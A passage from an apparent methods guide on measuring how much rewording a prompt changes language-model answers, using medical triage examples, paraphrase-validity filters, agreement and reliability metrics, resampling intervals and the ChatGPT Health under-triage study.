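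*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) explains why a similarity check can miss a change in meaning. Reversing an instruction usually takes one or two words, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the wording. In Frias's test texts, reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. He also audited a working system that flagged a rewritten instruction if its similarity to the original fell below 0.60. The check missed all 56 edits that broke the meaning, including a change from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which scored 0.96. It did worst on weakened obligations ("must" to "should") and changed quantities, not on negation. The failures on quantities are a good reason to compare every number and unit separately in a medical test set, which simple software can do.

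Embeddings contain some of the information needed to tell paraphrases from reversals. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best configurations scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But no single threshold worked well, and his main comparison had only ten pairs per condition.

### Checking entailment in both directions

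Alkaeed and colleagues instead checked whether each text follows from the other. They used a natural language inference model, which takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They ran the model on each pair in both directions. A rewording has probably added something if the original doesn't entail it, and has probably lost something if it doesn't entail the original. For example, "my left calf is swollen" entails "my left leg is swollen", but the reverse fails because the swelling could be in the thigh.

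A rewording passed one inference model if

$$e_{\text{forward}}\ge 0.85,\qquad e_{\text{backward}}\ge 0.85,$$

where *e* is the probability of entailment, and if the probability of contradiction stayed below a second threshold in both directions. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the entailment rule already keeps contradiction at or below 0.15.

Three inference models checked every pair, and at least two had to pass it. Suppose the three models give a rewording forward and backward scores of 0.96 and 0.91, 0.93 and 0.88, and 0.90 and 0.79. The third model fails the rewording, but it stays in because the other two pass it. This rule has a weakness, because only one of the three models was trained on clinical text. If the two general models both miss a clinical distinction, they outvote the model most likely to detect it.

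The 0.85 threshold came from trying values between 0.70 and 0.90 and comparing the results with yes-or-no judgments from two language models. Faghih and colleagues used a looser threshold of 0.75 and a single inference model, but they also required language models to agree that the two questions meant the same thing.

Entailment checks can fail badly on unfamiliar text. When Frias replaced the similarity score with an inference model, the model ranked faithful rewrites above broken ones 83% of the time on one set of texts but only 53% of the time, close to chance, on a set written separately. The second set had just 40 rewrites, and he tested one model rather than a vote among several, so this doesn't show that the medical filter failed. But it does mean a tester should measure the filter's error rate by adding deliberate mistakes to the candidates, such as a deleted "not" or "fourteen days"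 for "four days", and counting how many the filter accepts. Someone who didn't help set the thresholds should write these mistakes.

### What survived the filters

| Stage | Rewordings left |
|---|---|
| 200 questions, ten candidates each | 2,000 |
| Two-way entailment | 1,776 |
| Review by two language models, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3 | 1,753 |
| Clinician's second look at the 23 rejects, 8 of them reinstated | 1,761 |

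One licensed clinician reviewed the rewordings that had passed the entailment check, without seeing the language models' verdicts, and judged that 98–99% kept their meaning. This is good evidence that few rewordings in the final set changed the meaning of the question. But because only one clinician reviewed them, we can't tell how often a second would have disagreed.

A bigger gap is that the clinician didn't review the 224 candidates that failed the entailment check, so nobody knows how many were valid. Alkaeed and colleagues found that reframed questions and lay language were among the rewordings that most often changed models' answers. If the filter also removed those kinds most often, the final set understates the wording variance. Readers can't check this because the published counts are split by question set, not by kind of rewording. A reject log should therefore record the kind of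 rewording, the check it failed and the fact that changed, and a person should read a sample of the rejects.

Human reviewers can disagree a lot about whether a rewording means the same thing. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, had two people judge each paraphrase and a third break ties. For synonym changes, agreement between the two was only 0.16 to 0.23 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, only one of the two accepted changing "missed a lot of work" to "avoided a lot of work".

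### Controlled and unconstrained rewordings

A tester can ask a model for five paraphrases without saying how they should differ, or specify each kind of change. Chataigner and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their framework, AUGMENT, specifies five kinds of change: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, formal style, and African American English. They chose these from linguistic research on how people write, because privacy rules make real user messages hard to get. Each paraphrase has to make only the requested change, keep the meaning, and sound like something a real user would write.

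GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the paraphrases, and people checked 4,452 of them. About 90% of the formal versions were valid, but only 33% of GPT-4o's active–passive switches and 39% of DeepSeek's were. Some invalid paraphrases changed a fact, such as one that turned "an engineering candidate for a software company" into a candidate "from" one. Others kept the meaning but sounded absurd, such as "a distressing relationship dissolution" for "a difficult break-up".

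To check meaning automatically, AUGMENT uses an embedding score with a threshold of 0.75, so it could accept a rewording that drops the word "not". Anyone who uses the framework for medicine should replace this check.

Chataigner and colleagues then tested nine models, and on average controlled rewordings and unconstrained paraphrases gave similar results. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, neither changed any model's accuracy by more than 1.8% of its original value. Some kinds of rewording had larger effects than the average. For Llama-3 8B, the controlled rewordings lowered accuracy by 0.12% overall, but formal style raised it by 1.92% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%. For Gemma 3 12B, switching between active and passive voice lowered accuracy on questions about disability by 7.3%, compared with 3.5% for unconstrained paraphrases.

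Some of these effects are probably due to chance. On BBQ, 16 of the 45 combinations of model and kind of rewording differed significantly from the original at the 5% level. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, only 2 of 45 did, which is about what chance alone would produce. The tests compare average accuracy, so they miss changes that cancel out.

The better argument for controlled rewording is that it covers more kinds of change. The researchers sorted the unconstrained paraphrases by kind using imperfect filters, which labeled most as formal style or synonyms and very few as preposition changes. A tester who just asks for paraphrases may therefore get many polite, formal messages and learn little about how the model handles other styles.

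### Hard cases

**Lay language.** Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in a clinical voice and in two patient voices, one concerned with money and work and the other with family and tradition. A second model checked that every original fact was still there, and three physicians who read 300 retellings found none missing or altered. But the patient versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and about half didn't give the age as a number. Between 79% and 94% of them, depending on which model counted, added some clinically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. The fact check looked for omissions, not additions. Singh and colleagues accept that these are not minimal pairs (texts that differ in only one respect). A strict two-way check should reject most of them.

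A rewording can be unusual and still belong in the test set if it keeps the meaning. In one test case, the clinical version says "no hallucinations", and the patient's version says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Given the clinical version, 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, but given the patient's version, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for visual hallucinations. The patient's version belongs in the test set because it still denies hallucinations. A version that replaces "calf" with "leg" should be left out because "leg" is less specific. If patients do say "leg", the tester can use it in every version, including the original, and treat that as a separate case.

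Filters against near-copies can remove rewordings that keep the timeline and change only the order in which it is told. Faghih and colleagues discarded a candidate if it and the original shared more than 80% of the words in the shorter text. Their rule would remove Dana's message 3, which shares about 90% of its words with message 1 but moves the flight from the middle to the beginning.

**Rewordings that are too close.** A loose filter can let through rewordings that barely differ. Alkaeed and colleagues split each text into overlapping runs of three units and regenerated a candidate if the runs it shared with another version made up more than 92% of the distinct runs in the two. MedQA questions average about 137 words in the sample that Singh and colleagues used. If the units are words, changing one word in a question that long leaves 132 shared runs out of 138, or 96%, which is over the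 limit. Changing two words that are far apart leaves 129 out of 141, or 91%, which is under it. A set full of such edits will make almost any model look stable. One remedy is to ask for different amounts of change. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) includes separate prompts for "minimal changes" and "substantial revision", and lists the medical concepts that rewriting added or removed.

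**Tone and urgency.** Dana might add "I'm really scared". Li and colleagues treat fear and panic as tone, not clinical evidence, so their software removes both when it turns a patient's message into a neutral case description. A second step checks that the clinical facts are still there. Removing them seems reasonable for a swollen calf, but anxiety can itself be a symptom, including of a clot that has reached the lungs. "It's getting worse by the hour" sounds urgent but also reports a change in the symptoms. The safest course is to report results for emotional versions separately, so that readers who think fear is relevant can leave them out.

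### The set defines the population

A test result applies to the kind of wording that went into it. Faghih and colleagues make this explicit by defining a model's success on a question *q* as a probability:

$$A_q=\Pr_{f\sim D_q}[\text{the model succeeds on } f]$$

Here *f* is one wording, drawn from *D<sub>q</sub>*, the distribution of reasonable ways to ask the question. Changing *D<sub>q</sub>* changes the same model's *A<sub>q</sub>*. The paper acknowledges that its wordings approximate real users' wordings but were not sampled from them.

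Every choice in the procedure changes *D<sub>q</sub>*. Faghih and colleagues kept only questions with at least five valid rewordings, which excluded questions that are hard to reword. Alkaeed and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword medical test questions and kept the rewordings that passed the filters. They plan to compare this set with paraphrases written by people. Until that comparison is done, a low flip rate on the set is weak evidence about how a model handles messages that someone like Dana types on her phone.

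A tester should define the population of messages in writing before generating any rewordings, for instance "messages in English from adults describing their own symptoms, with every fact on the sheet included". Real messages are the best guide to style. Without them, the tester can give the fact sheet to twenty people, ask each to write to the assistant in their own words, and put the results through the same checks. The hospital's own instructions to the model stay the same from patient to patient, so rewording them helps the developer choose good instructions but doesn't show how a patient's phrasing affects the model's decisions.

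### Four rewordings of Dana's message

Suppose the population is patients writing to a public health assistant, and message 1 is the original. Which of these messages should go into the test?

1. "Hello. I am a 46-year-old woman, and for the past two days my left calf has been painful and swollen. I was on a ten-hour flight four days ago. I have no chest pain or shortness of breath. Could you please tell me what I should do?"
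2. "I'm a 46-year-old woman. I was on a ten-hour flight four days ago, and my left calf has been swollen and painful ever since. I'm not short of breath and I have no chest pain. What should I do?"
3. "I'm a woman, 46. My left leg's been puffy and a bit sore for two days. I was on a ten-hour flight four days ago. No chest pain, and I'm not short of breath. What should I do?"
4. "46F, L calf swelling and pain x 2 days, 10-hour flight 4 days ago. Denies SOB and chest pain. What should she do?"

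**Accept the first.** It is more formal and more polite, but every item on the fact sheet is there and nothing is new.

The second version should be rejected because "ever since" moves the start of the symptoms from two days ago to four. Nearly all its words match message 1, so a similarity score would probably miss the change. The log entry should read "timing".

The third rewording doesn't belong in the set because "leg" doesn't specify the calf and "a bit sore" adds a degree of severity that message 1 doesn't give. "My left calf's been puffed up and painful" would have been just as informal and kept the facts.

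The fourth rewording should be rejected for this population. It keeps the facts ("SOB" is a standard abbreviation for shortness of breath), but "denies" and "she" show that a clinician is writing about a patient. It would work well for testing a tool that nurses use, so the log should give the reason for rejection as "wrong population", not "changed meaning".

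## Running the test and choosing a measure

Once the rewordings have passed their checks, the tester can send them to the model. In the basic design, the tester runs every wording of each case several times, each time in a fresh session. A test with 100 cases, ten wordings per case and three runs per wording produces 3,000 answers.

Apart from the wording, the test setup should match the system that people will use, including technical settings such as compression and reasoning, which can affect the results. Alkaeed and colleagues mostly tested models in a compressed form that needs less memory. On one question set, rewording changed 7% of the answers from the compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, but 3% at full precision. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on partly harmful advice. The effect hardly showed in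 the model's answers when it reasoned first, but was plain when reasoning was off.

For the same reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce sampling variance, unless the lower setting is the one being studied.

Server load can change a model's answers, so a tester who runs all the repeats at night and all the rewordings at midday may mistake the effect of load for an effect of wording. Mixing the two kinds of call over the same period avoids this.

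### The retest baseline

Suppose a tester sends 100 cases to an assistant in their original wording and then in a new one, and the recommended level of care changes in 12 of them. The tester also sends the original wording a second time, and 9 recommendations change. That 9% is the *retest baseline*, the flip rate for an identical prompt, so most of the 12 changes would probably have occurred without any rewording.

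The arithmetic is simple when there are two options. Suppose the model recommends urgent care with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> after one wording and *p*<sub>2</sub> after another. Two answers to the first wording disagree with probability 2*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>), and likewise for the second. Answers to different wordings disagree with probability *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>). Subtracting the average disagreement within wordings from the disagreement between them gives

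$$p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)-\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]=(p_1-p_2)^2$$

The excess over the baseline therefore depends only on how far the wording moves the probability. At temperature 1, Dana's messages 1 and 2 lead to urgent care 73% and 40% of the time. Answers to different messages disagree 55% of the time, while answers to the same message disagree 44% of the time on average. The 11-point excess is the square of the difference between the two urgent-care probabilities (0.33² ≈ 0.11).

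The same formula helps in reading published results. Faghih and colleagues found an excess for Qwen-3 8B, with 17.2% across wordings against 6.6% across repeats. This means that the chance of a right answer typically differs by about 33 percentage points between two wordings, a large effect that isn't obvious from the raw 17.2%.

A model with a low baseline (little variation across repeated runs of the same prompt) can still be sensitive to wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models the same gene data with two similar prompts. The results differed between the prompts even when each prompt's results were highly stable across runs. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, though, so some of the difference in results may have been legitimate.

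A test that compares rewording a prompt with repeating it needs the same number of answers for each. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whether they agreed with 200 statements about social groups. They used five wordings, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?", at temperature zero. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. For 320 of these combinations, they also repeated an identical prompt, but sent it only three times, and the answer changed in 6.3%.

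But five answers have more chances to differ than three. When Gan and colleagues compared three wordings with three repeats, the figures were 10.5% for the wordings and 6.3% for the repeats. For single pairs of answers, disagreement was 7.00% across wordings and 4.17% across identical calls, so more than half of the apparent wording effect occurred even when the prompt stayed the same.

One wording also contributed much of the excess. Of the ten possible sets of three wordings drawn from the five, the six that include "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?" had an average change rate of 11.6%, compared with 8.9% for the other four. "As written" could be read as an instruction to ignore context, so this wording may not be equivalent to the others.

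To find out whether one particular kind of change matters, such as a patient sounding unsure, testers also need a baseline of ordinary paraphrases. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Compared to What?* that swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to 919 medical exam questions. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so the 14.9% figure alone doesn't show gender bias.

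Yang and colleagues also tested two Llama models on changes of gender and style. Of 24 combinations of model, task and kind of change, 14 had effects larger than sampling variance. Only 2 of those 14 were still distinguishable from the effects of paraphrases that changed the same share of tokens. These tests used only 100 patient descriptions, so they could easily have missed small effects. They still show that a retest baseline alone can't identify which feature of a rewording caused a change.

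### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the decision differ from the one under our current wording? | Flip rate | A baseline wording |
| How often would two patients with the same case get different decisions? | Pairwise disagreement | Decisions only |
| How far does a score move? | Standard deviation | Numerical scores |
| Do wordings agree more than chance would produce? | Chance-corrected agreement | A reasonable mix of decisions |
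| Does wording shift the model's probabilities? | Change in confidence, or Jensen–Shannon divergence | Access to probabilities |
| Can any wording in the set change whether the answer is right? | Worst-case instability | Reference answers |
| How often are several wordings all answered correctly? | Reliable@*k* | Reference answers |

The flip rate compares each rewording with a baseline wording. If *d*<sub>0</sub> is the decision under the baseline wording and *d<sub>j</sub>* is the decision under rewording *j*, the flip rate for one case with *m* rewordings is

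$$F=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[d_j\neq d_0]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they match, and the tester averages *F* over all cases. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose eight of a case's ten wordings lead to urgent care and two to a routine appointment. If the baseline is one of the eight, the flip rate is 2/9, or 22%. If it is one of the two, the flip rate is 8/9, or 89%. The flip rate is a sensible measure when one wording has a special status, such as the instructions a hospital already uses.

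Patients' messages have no official version, so pairwise disagreement suits them better. It is the probability that two randomly chosen wordings lead to different decisions. If *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of wordings that lead to decision *c*,

$$D=1-\sum_c p_c^2$$

With two options, the chance that two randomly chosen wordings lead to different decisions is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of wordings that lead to one of the options. This chance is 0.32 when 80% of wordings lead to urgent care, and it can't exceed 0.5. If the tester has only ten wordings, it is better to count the pairs directly. Eight urgent and two routine decisions give 16 differing pairs out of 45, or 36%. This is higher than 32% because the formula also pairs each wording with itself.

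Neither measure reflects how far apart the decisions are. A change from self-care to an ambulance counts the same as a change from a routine appointment to urgent primary care. For triage, the tester should also report how many changes span more than one level and how many lead to less urgent care.

The flip rate also depends on how much of the prompt a paraphrase changes. As Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6% to 14% on one triage question and from 5% to 13% on another.

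Some systems return a list, such as possible diagnoses. Two lists rarely match exactly, so testers measure their overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two. Jack, Lehman and colleagues used it in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) to compare product recommendations from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Lists from repeats of the same prompt had an average overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. For rewordings such as "best CRM" and "top CRM" (software for managing customers), the average was 0.29. The repeats used a separate set of prompts, so differences between the two sets may explain some of the gap.

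For a numerical score, the usual measure is the standard deviation across a case's wordings:

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(x_j-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the average score under wording *j*, $\bar{x}$ is the average over all *m* wordings, and dividing by *m* − 1 accounts for the wordings being a sample. In the earlier worked example, case A averaged 50, 40 and 60 under its three wordings, so *s* is 10. Whether a spread of that size matters depends on the threshold for action. If urgent care starts at a score of 45, the second wording changes the decision, but if it starts at 70, all three wordings lead to the same decision. Sampling variance also adds to *s*, and an analysis of variance components can remove it.

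Chance-corrected agreement allows for the fact that two wordings will often agree simply because one decision is very common. Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. If an assistant recommends a routine appointment in 95% of cases under both wordings, chance alone gives 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% agreement. An observed agreement of 92% then gives a kappa of only 0.16. The high raw agreement was hiding the fact that the two wordings mostly picked out different patients as urgent.

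Kappa becomes unreliable when nearly all decisions are the same, because a handful of cases then determines its value. Yang and colleagues found the same problem with two related measures, mutual information and the phi coefficient. On a question where a model said yes to 99 of 100 cases, neither measure could detect even large simulated effects. Testers should always report raw agreement alongside kappa.

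### Shifts that don't change the decision

A model's probability of recommending urgent care could fall from 95% to 85% without changing its most likely answer. The flip rate misses that shift if the tester records only the top answer. Alkaeed and colleagues therefore also measured the change in confidence,

$$\Delta C=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|C_0-C_j|$$

where *C* is the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. This measure has a serious blind spot, because the chosen answer can change. Dana's message 1 gives urgent care 73%, and message 2 gives a routine appointment 60%. The change in confidence is 13 points, although the probability of urgent care fell by 33. If both probabilities had been 60%, the measure would have been zero even though the decision changed. In practice, Alkaeed and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's change in confidence and its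 flip rate, so stable confidence is no guarantee of a stable decision.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities of all the options. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities and *M* is their average,

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac12\sum_c P_c\log_2\frac{P_c}{M_c}+\frac12\sum_c Q_c\log_2\frac{Q_c}{M_c}$$

This measure is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two sets have no option in common. For Dana's two messages it is 0.08. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, it detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. But it requires the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide, and it doesn't suit free-text answers. A detectable shift may have little practical effect. When Yang and colleagues changed the gender in short biographies, Qwen3-32B became measurably less likely to choose "professor" over "nurse"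 for women, but the flip rate was only 0.7 points higher than when they paraphrased the text.

### The worst wording in the set

Worst-case instability asks whether any wording of a case changes the answer from right to wrong or the reverse. If *s<sub>j</sub>* is 1 when the answer under wording *j* is right and 0 when it is wrong, the instability of a case is

$$I=\max_j s_j-\min_j s_j$$

which is also either 0 or 1. Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 small medical and general models with up to ten rewordings per question. Average flip rates were between 7% and 17%, but worst-case instability was between 15% and 37%. Sampling variance can't explain these figures, because the answers came directly from the models' probabilities with no random pick.

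The measure rises with the number of wordings, so a result means little without that number. If a model decides a case correctly under 90% of wordings, a test with three randomly chosen wordings will find a change 27% of the time. With five wordings it will find one 41% of the time, and with ten, 65%.

A model can also have low instability because it is consistently wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest instability on the MedQA exam questions, 15%, but answered only 29% of the original questions correctly. Switches from one wrong answer to another don't count, so a model could tell a patient who needs an ambulance to stay at home under one wording and to book a routine appointment under another, and its instability would still be zero. Gan and colleagues used the share of cases with more than one decision across the set, which counts such switches and needs no reference answers.

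### Accessibility profiles

The probability of success across wordings, defined earlier as *A<sub>q</sub>*, is what Faghih and colleagues call a question's *accessibility*, or *A* for short. The accessibility profile is the full spread of *A* over all the questions in a test. Two summaries of it describe what happens when the model faces *k* independently chosen wordings:

$$\text{Access@}k=E[1-(1-A)^k]\qquad\qquad \text{Reliable@}k=E[A^k]$$

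*E* means the average over questions. Access@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and Reliable@*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. For a health assistant, Reliable@5 is the chance that five patients with the same condition, each writing in their own words, all get the right advice.

The two assistants compared earlier are both right 80% of the time, but they score very differently on these measures. Model X is right on 80% of the wordings of every case, while model Y is right on every wording of 80% of the cases and never right on the other 20%.

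| | Average success | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.80 | 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 1.00 | 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 |
| Model Y | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Model X therefore suits users who can check and retry, and model Y suits advice like Dana's. With two attempts, Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average success, so if two models have the same average, the one with the higher Access@2 has a lower Reliable@2 by the same amount.

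Real models show the same pattern. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B differed by at most 0.1 points in average success, but Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5.

Estimating Reliable@*k* from a small set of wordings takes some care. Raising the observed share of successes to the power *k* gives an answer that is too high on average. If *c* of *m* wordings succeed, the unbiased estimate for that case is

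$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

which is the chance that *k* different wordings from the set are all among the successes. With eight successes in ten wordings and *k* = 5, it is 56/252, or 0.22. That is lower than 0.33 because the fifth power of 0.8 allows the same successful wording to come up more than once.

The profile also shows the share of questions that depend on the wording. For the typical model, this was 37% on exam questions (MMLU), as mentioned earlier, 55% on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), and between 20% and 24% on two mathematics tests and a test of using software tools. It was 6% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, but the typical model answered only 3% of those correctly, so there were few correct answers for a rewording to change. Testing more wordings could only raise these shares. Variation between repeated runs also inflates them somewhat, even under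 greedy decoding.

Faghih and colleagues also calculated both summaries when they compared rewording with rerunning. Using five wordings instead of five repeats of one wording lowered Reliable@5 by 0.5 to 11.3 points and raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points. Both changes were significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. A developer who only reruns one prompt will therefore overestimate how dependable the model is for people who phrase things differently.

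### How certain is the result?

The 3,000 answers come from only 100 cases, so they are not independent. Suppose an assistant is right about 80 of the 100 patients whatever the wording. The usual standard error of a proportion is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 0.7 points for *n* = 3,000. But each patient's 30 answers are all right or all wrong, so *n* should be 100, and the standard error is 4 points. Miller found the same problem in real data. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

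The remedy is to resample cases, not individual answers. A common method is the bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 cases at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the wordings and runs of each drawn case together.
3. Calculate the disagreement across wordings, the disagreement across repeats, and the difference between them.
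4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the 95% interval.

Kaplan resamples whole questions in this way because answers to paraphrases of one question are correlated. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, has a function for this. Both rates should come from the same draw, as in the tests by Yang and colleagues, because a borderline case is likely to raise both rates.

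The result to report is the interval for the difference from the retest baseline. In the example with 12 changes after rewording and 9 after repeating, the difference is 3 points. If the two kinds of change were unrelated, the 95% interval would run from about −5.5 to 11.5 points. That range includes zero, so the tester could not say whether rewording had any effect.

Rerunning the whole test and reporting how much the total score varies is not enough, because it leaves out the variation that comes from which questions happen to be in the test (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). If a model always gives the same answers and gets 50 of 100 questions right, its score never varies between runs, but a different sample of 100 questions could easily have given 45 or 55.

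Adding cases usually helps more than adding runs. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, using two runs per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and using four cuts it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds, but doubling the number of questions always halves it. The same reasoning applies to wordings. In the data of Faghih and colleagues, testing two wordings on half of the questions took no more runs than an ordinary test. On the four sets with at least 600 questions, this method estimated average success, Access@2 and Reliable@2 to within 5 points at least 95% of the time, but it often failed to do so on smaller sets. A retest baseline also requires extra runs.

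What to resample depends on what the tester wants to generalise to. Gan and colleagues calculated four intervals for the difference of 4.25 points between three wordings and three repeats:

| What they resampled | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model and statement | 0.97 to 7.47 |
| Statements, keeping all eight models together | 0.62 to 8.00 |
| Models, keeping each model's 40 statements together | −0.53 to 8.97 |
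| Models and statements | −2.38 to 11.06 |

The intervals that treat the eight models as fixed exclude zero, so there is reasonable evidence that rewording mattered for this group on statements like these. The intervals computed by resampling models include zero. Eight models are too few to support a claim about models in general, especially as the difference for individual models ranged from −8.25 to 15 points. A hospital that has bought one assistant doesn't need to generalise to others, so it can resample only its cases. But it has to test that assistant, because an average over eight other models is weak evidence about the one its patients will use.

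## When the answer format or the scoring creates the variance

A flip rate counts changes in a label, such as "urgent primary care". The label depends on the model's advice, the answer format, and how the tester turns a reply into a label. Suppose the assistant answers Dana's message 1 with "See your GP today, or go to an emergency department if they can't fit you in", and message 2 with "Go to an emergency department today unless your GP can see you". Dana would do much the same thing in either case, but a scorer that labels each reply by the first service named would count a flip.

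Scoring can also hide a real change. If the scale has a level called "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", "be seen today" and "be seen the day after tomorrow" may both get that score.

| Method | How it can create a change | How it can hide one |
|---|---|---|
| Forced letter | A model that is torn between two levels has to pick one | Two different plans get the same letter |
| Strict text match | The software looks for "urgent care" and misses "same-day appointment" | The software finds "ambulance" in "you don't need an ambulance" |
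| Second model as scorer | The scorer labels two equivalent replies differently | The scorer gives two different replies the label it expects for the case |

### Where the 51.6% came from

The best-documented dispute about this concerns ChatGPT Health, a feature OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Nature Medicine) that the feature under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the reference answer. The study received wide media coverage.

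The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with objective data (such as vital signs and laboratory results) and one without. They then varied four details in each of these 60 vignettes: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether the message included a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms, and whether it mentioned an obstacle to getting care. Using every combination gave 16 variants per vignette and 960 prompts, each sent once.

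The model had to choose A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians set the reference answers, and for half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. One of these vignettes, about a swollen calf after long-haul travel, is close to Dana's case, and both C and D counted as correct for it.

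Only four vignettes in the main test had D as the sole correct answer. With 16 variants each, they produced the 64 responses behind the headline:

| Under-triaged responses | With objective data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), recommending C each time. Asthma accounts for 28 of these errors and ketoacidosis for the other five. When the researchers later tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it under-triaged in none of 128 responses. The 51.6% rate therefore applies to two conditions, not to emergencies in general. The researchers also ran each variant only once, so we can't tell whether the five ketoacidosis errors came from the variants or from sampling.

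The same data show that scoring can hide changes. In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, the remark from family or friends raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Across these vignettes, 40 recommendations changed, but fewer than 20 of the 480 responses fell outside the accepted range, so an accuracy score would have missed at least half of the changes.

Every prompt asked the model for a short explanation, one letter and a confidence score. It told the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. A reviewer suggested letting the model answer freely and mapping its replies to the scale afterwards. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, the researchers replied that they had not tested other prompts and had required a letter to make the scoring reproducible. They accepted that this requirement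 might suppress hedged advice and listed that among the paper's limitations. But they argued that their clear, complete vignettes were a best case, so errors were unlikely to be rarer with real patients.

### One asthma case, 0% or 100%

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran two studies to find out how much the prompt template mattered. The first used 17 new scenarios, which language models wrote under a physician's direction. For one of them, an asthma attack, the researchers kept the content fixed and changed only the required reply. They ran each version 25 times per model and counted how often the model recommended emergency care:

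| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

These differences are too large to be sampling variance. A tester would conclude that three of the models miss this emergency if they used only letter answers, and that none do if they used only free text. But this is a single case, chosen because asthma had caused most of the original errors.

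Across all 17 scenarios, the models scored 70.1% when they answered patient-style messages freely and 63.6% when they had to follow the template. This comparison also changed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), so it doesn't isolate the effect of the answer format. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers argued that natural interaction "rescues" triage. They now say their evidence doesn't support this as a general claim, because their second study found the opposite.

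### Sixty vignettes in four formats

In the second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models one variant of each of the 60 original vignettes in four formats. Accuracy is the share of answers within the accepted range.

| Wording | Required reply | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Explanation, letter and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
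| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

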